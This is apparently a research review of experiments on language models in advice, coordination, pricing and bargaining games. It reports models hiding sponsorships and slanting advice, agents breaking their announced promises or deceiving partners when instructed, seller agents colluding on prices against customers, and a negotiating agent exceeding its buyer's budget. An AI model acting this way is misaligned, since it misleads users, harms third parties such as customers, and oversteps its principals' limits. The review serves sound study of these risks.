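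None of these models adopted the equilibrium without the hint. The researchers conclude that the models have the ability to do so but lack the inclination. The evidence for the ability is good, at least with the hint. The evidence about inclination is weaker, because the hint increased the sender's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The results therefore don't show whether the models would stay precise if vagueness reduced their loss.

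### How the decoder misread the messages

The researchers nearly drew the opposite conclusion about GPT-5.5 because of their statistical receiver, or decoder. Its original version took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from those numbers to the states. This works well if every message is a bare number, but the hint changed how the models wrote. The same batch could contain "Interval 7", "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" and an ordinary decimal, and the decoder treated 7, 0.51 and the decimal as values on the same scale.

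With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated intervals from the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80 percent of its messages. But the decoder's results implied that it distinguished only two intervals, with an information score of 0.17. The researchers corrected the decoder by handling each message format separately, for example by reading a stated interval as its midpoint. GPT-5.5's score then rose to 0.54, almost equal to the equilibrium's 0.53.

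They also found that the formula for counting intervals penalised each additional one so heavily that it could never count more than two. An alternative decoder used sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, but these didn't preserve the value of a figure such as 0.0592. The decoder therefore classified nearly complete revelation as close to babbling.

The decoder misread GPT-5.5's messages consistently, so nothing in the analysis revealed the error. The researchers found it by scoring the raw messages. They then added a simple check that searches each message for an interval and compares it directly with the correct one. Other experiments on language agents need a similar check, because a prompt that changes what a model tries to communicate can also change how it writes.

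### Are the models simply honest?

When the engineer's bridge needed 0.40, the models sent 0.52. That number is false if it is a report of the state, but if it is a recommendation, it accurately states the sender's preference. The prompt didn't specify which it should be. Either way, "truthful" in the study's title is a better description of how much the messages reveal than of whether they are true.

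The models resemble the students in Cai and Wang's experiment who expected the receiver to believe them and so named the action they wanted. The prompts may have encouraged this. In the theory, both parties know the bias, but none of the prompts told the model that the receiver knew it. If the receiver doesn't know it, naming s + b is an excellent strategy. The models' messages may therefore have been a good response to a game in which the receiver doesn't know the bias, rather than a mistake in the intended game.

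The researchers checked whether the models understood the payoffs by asking them for the receiver's ideal action and the sender's. The reasoning models got both right in 41 of 45 cases, compared with 39 of 60 for the others. Misunderstood payoffs therefore can't explain most of what the reasoning models did. But these questions didn't cover what the model thought the receiver knew or how it expected the receiver to respond. Adding a sentence such as "The receiver knows your bias" to the prompt would be an easy way to test whether these beliefs matter.

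The numerical format probably contributed as well. A model that sees 0.400000 and has to send one short message will naturally send a number, and it has no agreed code for "low" and "high". But the format doesn't force anyone to reveal the state. Cai and Wang's students also sent messages about numbers, and they usually said "9" when their bias was 4. That bias was half the width of their scale, while the models' largest bias was 0.12 of theirs. When the students' bias was 1.2, or 0.15 of the scale, their messages also followed the secret number closely. Models and people may therefore differ less than the main result suggests. The model study never reached a bias of 0.25, where talk should in theory convey nothing.

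Training for helpfulness is another plausible cause of this behaviour. The sender gives a precise answer and asks for what it wants according to the prompt, which is roughly what a helpful assistant would do. But all eight models had already had such training, so comparing the same model before and after it would be a better test.

### Advice in ordinary language

Advisers who use ordinary language can mislead by what they emphasise or omit. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to help customers book flights. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain sponsored airlines. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at almost twice the price, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

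In another test, customers had already chosen a flight that wasn't sponsored. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but when models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. When Claude 4.5 Opus brought up a sponsored flight, it almost never described it more favourably, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95 percent of the time.

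The size of the conflict of interest mattered less than the theory might suggest. The researchers set the company's commission at 1, 10 or 20 percent, and most models responded to it less consistently than to the customer's wealth. Instructions about whom to serve had a larger effect than the commission. Most models shifted toward whichever party the prompt favoured, but GPT-5.1's rate of recommending the sponsored flight was often above 90 percent even when the prompt told it to serve only the customer.

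*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) similarly found that models recommending books relied more on slant than on invention. Models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, but made outright false claims only 3 points more often. Without that instruction, they described the two groups of books almost identically.

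This differs from the advice game, where telling models to maximise their payoff changed almost nothing. One likely reason is that advice given as a bare number leaves no room for emphasis. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) gives some support to this idea. It repeated the flight test with twelve models and found that customers could nearly eliminate sponsored recommendations by adding a short request for a table. The strongest request cut the rate by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero for two OpenAI models.

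A model's bias can also come from its own opinions. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side. In fresh conversations, they then asked it to argue for a given side or to advise a user who leaned one way. All six could argue for either side at nearly full strength. But they behaved very differently as advisers on public policy:

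- GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's view.
- Grok 4.6 tended to push its own.
- Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies.

Muse and Sonnet behave alike, but Muse was withholding strong opinions, while Sonnet mostly had none. When the researchers forced both models to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 percent.

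Across all the topics, users often got slanted help without any warning. When a user described a hypothetical case and leaned against the model's own choice, 46 percent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of all the critical replies, 85 percent did not mention that the model had a view. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, since every model could set its opinion aside. That seems right, but comparing finished models can't show which part of the training caused the differences, or whether anyone intended them.

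Here, as in the advice game, what a model can do on request poorly predicts what it does by default. In the commercial and opinion studies, models seldom state plain falsehoods but often leave out something the listener would want to know, which is also evidence against the idea that they are simply honest.

### Models that know the adviser's bias

A model in the treasurer's position needs to discount advice according to the adviser's motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this with short scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine. Each scenario described someone recommending a product, how close that person was to the listener, and how much they would earn from the recommendation. The researchers compared the model's assessment of the product with that of an ideal reasoner with the same views about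 the adviser's trustworthiness and incentives.

The two matched closely for GPT-4o (correlation 0.91) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.85), but less closely for the reasoning models o1 (0.71) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.33). DeepSeek-R1 did fairly well (0.79) when the adviser addressed it directly, but showed no sensitivity to the adviser's motives (−0.14) when it was helping a user who had received the advice, which is worrying for agents that act on someone else's behalf.

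A high correlation shows that a model discounts more when it has more reason to, but not that it discounts by the right amount. A model that always discounted by half the proper amount could still produce a high correlation. People also find it hard to get the amount right. Lorè and colleagues cite some experiments in which human receivers gave biased messages too much weight, and others in which they discounted them too strongly.

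The models did much worse with real advertising. When Wu and colleagues gave three of them transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, every correlation was below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was still only 0.31. The models did better with short transcripts than with long ones, so the extra material may have distracted them.

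*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) reports a similar problem with evidence. In one test, an analyst claimed that a company kept 49 percent of its customers, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points based on 2,400 accounts. Such precision is impossible with so few accounts. When asked to review a claim like this on its own, all six models identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. But when the models had to combine several conflicting sources, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight.

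A checklist of the exact flaws to look for helped some models, but it also made them rely less on sound figures. On a scale where 1 means following the analyst completely and 0 means following the other sources, the checklist lowered the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.39 and that of valid ones by 0.18. This model therefore became somewhat more selective, but it also gave considerably less weight to good information.

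*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that large models weigh courtroom evidence roughly as probability theory recommends. But the receivers in this study eventually saw all the evidence, so they didn't have to allow for anything the prosecution might have hidden.

None of these experiments gives a model the treasurer's exact problem, in which the adviser says 0.52, her bias is 0.12, and the receiver has to choose a number. The receivers that knew the adviser's incentives were old models, such as GPT-4o and o1. GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6 have not yet been tested as senders in the advice game, nor have the stronger Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. A study that paired such models and told both sides the bias could show whether receivers learn to subtract it and whether senders then add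 more.

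## When does talk help agents coordinate, and who pays for it?

Talk helps language agents coordinate when they gain from settling on the same plan and then keep to it. If some agents abandon the plan, the agents that believed them lose out. If the agents are sellers that settle on high prices, their customers pay more.

### One sentence before each move

The largest experiment on this, by Lorè and colleagues, used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. In each pair, two copies of the same model played ten rounds of one game without knowing when it would end. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; the Stag Hunt; Snowdrift, where each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner; and Harmony, where A is the better move whatever the partner does. The prompt presented the game in one of six ways, either neutrally or as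 a dealing between rival firms, companies setting environmental policy, friends, colleagues or nations. Half of the pairs exchanged one short sentence before each move. The experiment ran 100 pairs for every combination of these conditions, or 19,200 pairs in total.

The researchers mainly measured how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next. Agents switched 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Talk made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing. It made play less steady in five, all of which involved Falcon or Gemma playing as friends or colleagues.

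Here the agents mostly settled on A, the cooperative move, and earned more. Steady play alone doesn't ensure this, since two agents can also defect steadily.

| Game | Rounds in which both played A: without / with messages | Payoff per agent per round: without / with messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 42% / 72% | 2.34 / 2.74 |
| **Snowdrift** | 48% / 75% | 2.25 / 2.81 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 56% / 83% | 3.38 / 4.37 |
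| **Harmony** | 58% / 83% | 3.40 / 4.43 |

These averages depend heavily on how Qwen and Granite behaved without messages. About 92 percent of Qwen agents and 83 percent of Granite agents switched between A and B after every round. An agent that picked its moves at random would switch at most half the time on average, so this was a mechanical pattern. It appeared even in Harmony, where playing B is always a mistake. In the Stag Hunt, two agents that alternate in step earn 5 and 1 in turn, or 3 on average, so they would have earned more by settling on A. Qwen and Granite account for about 96 percent of the average gain in that game, while Falcon's payoff rose only from 4.12 to 4.14.

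For Gemma and Falcon alone, switching fell from about 34 percent to 23 percent, a much smaller benefit. Lorè and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Granite may have avoided repeating the last letter they wrote, but the researchers didn't test this by presenting the earlier rounds differently. The letter A also stood for the cooperative move in all four games, so we can't tell from the payoffs whether the models increasingly favored cooperation or the letter itself.

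*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma. It included versions in which the models always chose their most probable answer, and others in which 50 agents played their neighbours in a network. In both, whether messages made play more stable depended on the model.

### Why the messages had an effect

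The theory of talk about intentions concerns statements such as "I will play A", but the prompt in this experiment told agents not to disclose their action or strategy in their messages. Lorè and colleagues ran three further tests to find out what the messages did instead.

They first replayed recorded games up to each move, changed only the latest message, and asked the model to choose again. They calculated the expected rate of switching from the model's probability of choosing A in successive rounds. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message. A few irrelevant sentences, beginning with "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7 points, but the same sentences increased it by 8 points when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. So almost any extra text made Qwen switch somewhat less, but the content mattered once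 a message seemed to come from the partner.

The partner's latest message made no clear difference for Granite, although talk had reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points in full games. Most of that effect must therefore have built up over several rounds, perhaps through Granite's own earlier messages.

In another test, the researchers paired the partner's last move with one of two standard messages. In the friendly message, the partner said it would seek the mutually beneficial outcome, and in the selfish one, it said it would put its own score first. After the partner had played A, Gemma's expected switching was 12 points higher with the selfish message than with the friendly one. After the partner had played B, it was 24 points lower. Granite showed a similar reversal. These models seem to play more steadily when a partner's words fit its recent behaviour, though what counts as fitting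 differs from game to game.

The last test examined the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. The researchers found a pattern that distinguished friendly messages from selfish ones and removed it whenever the model chose a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they did this at the most sensitive point in Qwen, its rate of switching moves between rounds rose from 6 percent to 70 percent, although its confidence in each move remained high. This suggests that steady play depends on the pattern. But the researchers didn't test the effect of removing a random pattern of the same size, which may also have disrupted play.

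### Forgiving mistakes, and exploiting forgiveness

Messages have a clearer role when agents can explain their moves. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each intended move had a one-in-ten chance of flipping, so a defection might be an accident. Without messages, two ordinary agents tended to retaliate out of step with each other until both defected for good. After a round of mutual defection, they returned to cooperation 9 percent of the time without messages and 22 percent of the time with them. The agents' promises were reliable, with only about 1 percent broken.

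The researchers had also told some agents to deceive, and these agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate. Deception earned them little, because a partner can retaliate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A deceiver averaged 1.69 points a round against an ordinary agent, while two ordinary agents playing each other averaged 2.33 each.

The result was very different in a four-player game in which agents either harvested apples or did the cleaning, which earned no reward but kept the apples growing. The three honest agents couldn't exclude a cheater without giving up the harvest themselves.

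| One deceiver among three benevolent agents | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver's payoff per round** | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| **Each benevolent agent's payoff** | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| **Group total** | 10.18 | 11.27 |

The group total was higher with talk, but the deceiver gained more than the whole increase. Its three companions were collectively worse off, which the total alone does not show. The deceiver was following instructions, so this result shows that a channel makes such abuse possible, but not how often agents would do it unprompted.

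### Do agents keep their word when breaking it pays?

Two related studies tested this without telling the models to deceive. The earlier one, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models six one-round games for three to five players. The prompt included the model's own announcement and those of the other players, and the model then chose its actual move. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases, with rates from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

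Many of these departures hurt no one. One game concerns a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of the group go. If three of five players have announced that they will go, and one of them stays home instead, the bar becomes fun for the other two. The models took departures of this kind 73 percent of the time when they were available, and took 38 percent of their chances to gain by hurting the group.

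The 56.6 percent figure is also a weak measure of dishonesty because the models had made no promises. The researchers assigned the announcements, and the prompt asked for the best outcome without saying whether keeping one's word mattered. Most of the models' explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, as one would expect if they treated the announcement as just another part of the prompt.

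The sequel, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fixed this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, read the others' announcements and then moved. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted the others.

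How often agents broke their announcements depended at least as much on the game as on the model. Claude never broke an announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member, so an agent does best to match the effort others expect. It broke 62 percent of its announcements in a game where someone has to volunteer for an unpleasant task. Llama's rates ranged from 10 percent in a fishing game to 98.6 percent in the bar game.

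The clearest case is a dinner where five people split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Each diner gains 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But if only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8, so the expensive dish is always the selfish choice. We can't tell from the rate of broken promises who was harmed, or whether anyone was. GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements, ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. Llama broke 98 percent of its announcements but earned 2.99, because it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

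In the games with the highest rates, agents had privately planned to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke. But the planning prompt may have suggested that words and actions could differ, because it asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say.

In some cases, agents learned from experience. Every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round of the dinner game, but only 6 percent did so in the second. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, nearly every agent began by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they were no more cooperative and still earned 2.

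Llama earned far less than the other models when it played with them. One Llama agent among four copies of GPT-5.2 earned 0.82 a round while the others earned 2.37. Among four copies of Claude, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. Llama seems to have treated the others' announcements as commitments, while the others treated announcements as cheap talk. Its losses were larger when it spoke last, after hearing every other announcement. The gap opened in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though Llama could see what the others had actually ordered. The gap was much smaller in the other games, where believing another agent doesn't raise that agent's earnings so directly.

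Some promises fail because the agent could never have kept them, even with good intentions. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise what their software doesn't allow them to do, such as following up tomorrow when they can't act after the conversation ends. A partner who asks only whether the agent would gain by lying will miss this problem.

### Sharing a resource

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, was a well-known early test of group cooperation. Five agents share a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. Each month they privately choose how much to take, learn what everyone took, and discuss what to do next.

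*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the arithmetic for its own version, in which the lake holds up to 100 units of fish and whatever remains after each harvest doubles, up to that limit. Five agents could therefore take 10 each, leaving 50 to grow back to 100, and repeat this for all 12 rounds. If each takes 12 instead, 40 units remain and grow to 80. The next harvest leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third round there aren't enough fish for everyone to take 12. By then the group has caught at most 160 units, compared with the 600 it could have caught over all 12 rounds.

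In the original study, few models sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the models couldn't reason about the long-term effects of their harvest. Talk can't help a group much if none of its agents has worked out how much they can harvest without depleting the resource.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), however, cites experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents could write rules for the lake as short computer programs and vote on them. They discussed the problem and wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted those laws down.

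### When all the agents think alike

Copies of the same model can work very well together. In a dinner game, five Llama agents earned almost the maximum available to a cooperating group, even though nearly all their announcements were false. The same habits greatly reduced Llama's earnings when it played with other models.

Identical agents arguably should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two copies always make the same choice, they either both cooperate and get a payoff of 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. An agent that knew this would have a reason to cooperate even in a single round.

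But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the opposite result. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their payoffs. Anthropic doesn't say what caused this. One plausible explanation is that each agent noticed at the same point that it could earn 5 by betraying a cooperative partner. A lone defector would gain from this, but when every copy defects at once, each gets 1. Talking adds little protection because the copies mostly tell each other what they already think.

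Similarity does more harm when agents need to do different things. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managing jobs for a system with limited capacity all started sending requests many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Agents could take turns by talking, but they need a way to decide who goes first. Two agents could toss a coin by each saying "odd" or "even", but this works badly if both are likely to pick the same word. When 30 of Anthropic's agents each had to name a piece of work on a shared project, 18 chose exactly the same name. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

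### Sellers who coordinate

The games so far include only the players' payoffs, so cooperation looks entirely good. But when sellers cooperate on prices, they can hurt customers, who aren't players. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for an item, and 100 customers would each pay up to $20 for it. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and divide equally if the prices match. Each seller can charge $18 or $16.

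| | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge $18** | $400 | $400 | $200 |
| **First charges $16, second $18** | $600 | $0 | $400 |
| **Both charge $16** | $300 | $300 | $400 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which $18 is the cooperative move. A message such as "let's both stay at $18" helps them as a promise to cooperate helped the pairs in the earlier experiments. It raises their joint profit by $200, all of which comes from the customers. In a real market, the higher price would also drive some customers away, so customers would lose more than the sellers gained.

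Anthropic tested a pricing game of this kind with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the sellers matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic doesn't report price levels for either version, so it isn't clear how much the private channel added to prices.

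The number of sellers makes this more surprising. Suppose anyone who undercuts the $18 price takes the whole market for one round, after which everyone charges $16 permanently. With two sellers, each earns more by holding the high price if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. The required chance rises to five sixths with three sellers and about 95 percent with eight, because each seller's share of the high profits shrinks while the reward for undercutting stays the same. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that theory predicts high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers, and that experiments with people confirm it.

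### High prices without a conversation

The best-known evidence that language models can coordinate without talking comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; revised August 2026). Two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and never mentioned cooperating with the competitor.

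The researchers ran 42 markets with two versions of the instructions. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, meaning the equilibrium of a single round. The first version repeated that profit was the goal and brought the sellers' combined profits close to a monopolist's. The second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and it led to lower prices than the first. Neither version would look suspicious to a regulator. The main result also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

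To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. So the notes affect prices, and avoiding price wars is part of the reason prices stayed high, though probably only part, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

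The agents also followed each other's prices, as one would expect if they punished price cuts. But under the instructions that led to higher prices, when a rival's price was a dollar lower, an agent's next price was only about 10 cents lower on average. Such mild punishment seems a weak deterrent, although we can't tell from averages of ordinary play how an agent would respond to a drastic cut.

Later studies have found that these results depend on how a firm sets up its agent. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning algorithms end up pricing near cost in this market, though some take millions of rounds. Language agents that set one price each round after reading the full history of rivals' prices kept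 prices high. Agents that saw only a summary, and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds, moved their prices toward the competitive level when they faced each other.

Differences between sellers can also protect customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the less patient agent has more reason to take a quick profit. But mixing different types of agent doesn't always protect customers. In some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while the other priced just below it, and both prices stayed well above cost.

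Most evidence from real markets concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a study of German petrol stations that found higher margins where two local competitors had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. This suggests that prices rose because the programs interacted, not just because each station got better at pricing.

Telling agents not to collude does not reliably stop them. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that sellers' agents drifted into charging high prices without a communication channel, and that warnings against collusion were often not enough when nothing in the market enforced them.

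### Agreement and parallel conduct

Competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing to fix prices, but it usually allows parallel conduct, where each firm reacts on its own to prices that anyone can see, for example by matching a competitor's advertised price. Parallel conduct would be hard to forbid, since firms in a competitive market do it too. Bichler and colleagues therefore avoid the word "collusion" for their results, while Fish and colleagues use it broadly, for any high prices that learning algorithms produce without human design.

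Anthropic's two pricing games fall on opposite sides of this line. The agents with a private channel made what looks like an ordinary price-fixing agreement and left a written record of it. The agents that had only the listings board exchanged no promises. Customers can lose in either case, and the same agents may behave in either way, depending on whether they have a private channel.

The law was written for people, who usually need to talk to coordinate, so looking for secret conversations catches much of the harm. If agents can coordinate just as well by watching prices, that search will miss more of it. Closing private channels still seems worthwhile, since it removes the easiest method. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models that had ways to communicate besides prices used them to collude.

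Responsibility is also hard to assign, because rules that attribute an agent's contracts to its user don't settle whether the user has joined a conspiracy. A merchant may have asked only for higher profits, and Fish and colleagues show that ChatGPT, when asked in advance, told the user it would not help form a cartel. Several merchants could each act in good faith and still end up with prices as high as a cartel's. American officials don't seem inclined to accept this as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

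An investigator with access to the system could rerun an agent's decision, which isn't possible with a human manager. The investigator could reset the agent to the moment before a price rise, change its notes or its rival's past prices, and see what it does. This could reveal whether the agent keeps prices high because it expects retaliation. But the test would have to use the firm's exact setup, including the form in which the agent receives its market data, because the same model may compete in one setup and keep prices high in another.

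## How well do language models bargain?

Current language models nearly always reach a deal when one is possible, but they differ in how much they get from it. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents haggle over prices with a scripted opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 took 69 percent of the surplus and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro took 52 percent, although both closed more than 99 percent of the possible deals. These figures are easier to judge alongside what theory predicts for a perfectly rational bargainer.

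### What a rational bargainer would get

The standard model of bargaining is Ariel Rubinstein's from 1982, in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus until one accepts. Each extra round multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor d, which is below 1. If d is 0.9, each extra round reduces the deal's value by a tenth.

Suppose both parties have the same d, and let x be the share that a proposer gets in equilibrium. A party that refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth dx now. The first proposer therefore has to offer dx and can keep the rest:

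x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d).

When d is 0.9, the first mover gets about 53 percent of the surplus, and the other party accepts at once. In the earlier bicycle sale, which had a $50 surplus, the price would be $63.68 if the buyer made the first offer and $66.32 if the seller did.

Differences in patience matter much more than who goes first. If the proposer's discount factor is d₁ and the other party's is d₂, the proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). A proposer with a factor of 0.9 who faces someone with 0.4 gets 94 percent. If they swap factors, the proposer gets 16 percent.

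The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal. For the bicycle, that is a price of $65, which splits the gains evenly. Rubinstein's result approaches this deal as d approaches 1.

Both results assume that the parties know the size of the surplus. When reservation prices are private, talk before the offers might help, but a seller should usually learn nothing from a buyer's claim to be poor. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining*, found, however, that talk can be informative if it also affects whether the other side keeps negotiating.

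Suppose a buyer who seems lukewarm gets a deal 60 percent of the time, at $52, while a buyer who admits being keen gets one 90 percent of the time, at $60. A buyer willing to pay $90 gains $27 on average by admitting it (0.9 × $30) and $22.80 by seeming lukewarm (0.6 × $38). A buyer willing to pay only $65 gains $4.50 on average by claiming to be keen and $7.80 by seeming lukewarm. Both buyers do best by telling the truth, so the seller has good reason to believe them.

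A skilled bargainer reaches a deal when there is a surplus and walks away when there isn't. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the skill of creating value, which enlarges the surplus, from that of claiming value, which means getting a larger share of it. Parties can create value when they negotiate over several issues, but if only the price is at stake, they can only compete for shares. Suppose a job candidate would give up $6,000 of salary to start a month later, and the delay would cost the employer $2,000. A late start with $4,000 less salary leaves each of them $2,000 better off.

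### Agreeing to a loss

Language models bargained poorly in the first tests. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) reviews this early work. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 agents reached markedly fewer deals when some of the parties were greedy or hostile. In NegotiationArena, a 2024 benchmark, agents could raise their payoffs by 20 percent with tactics such as pretending to be desperate. Agents also ignored their principals' limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought it.

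*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the study of bargaining in supply chains, shows how often older models accepted deals that were worse than no deal. In the study, a supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop resells it for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and their instructions forbid them to accept a loss. The study compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, mostly by having each model play both sides.

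GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 36 percent of its negotiations. The rate was 20 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, 2.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and close to zero for the six stronger models. In most of these contracts, the shop agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. For example, a shop that expects to sell 40 units at $60 each will earn $2,400 on average, so if it pays $2,500 for them, it will lose $100 on average.

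The older models seem to have struggled mainly to work out their limit, since at least GPT-4o-mini could keep to a limit it was given. Zhang and colleagues gave it a reservation price, and it never made a deal when there was no surplus. But when it had to calculate its profit from resale value, delivery costs and overheads, it lost money on about a third of the deals it closed.

Newer models calculate much more accurately than older ones. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 got its calculations right 5 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent for GPT-5 and 100 percent for GPT-5.2. The 13 models tested also rarely accepted less than they could get by walking away. The worst, ERNIE 4.5, respected that limit 95 percent of the time. This is partly because Zhu and colleagues had screened out models that failed to walk away from an impossible deal in an earlier test.

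### Creating value, and losing it to delay

In the main tests of the supply-chain study, agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95 percent of the largest possible surplus. But they took three rounds on average, while rational bargainers in equilibrium would need 1.25. Once the researchers discounted the payoffs for delay, the agents kept 66 percent of the possible surplus, compared with 96 percent in equilibrium.

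The 66 percent depends heavily on the discount factors in the prompts, which ranged from 0.9 down to 0.4. With a factor of 0.4, one extra round cuts a party's payoff by 60 percent. Real agents exchange offers in seconds, so delay would reduce payoffs far less unless someone had to approve each offer. The study calls the discounted figure a stress test. Its undiscounted results are a better guide to what a firm would lose today, which is about 5 percent of the surplus on average and about 1 percent with the best models.

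The language agents seem to take extra rounds because they deal with private information more crudely. In equilibrium, a supplier who moves first makes an offer that only a shop with high demand would accept, and a shop with low demand makes a counteroffer. The agents instead opened at about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, and adjusted from there. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) but realised more of the surplus before discounting (99 percent compared with 91).

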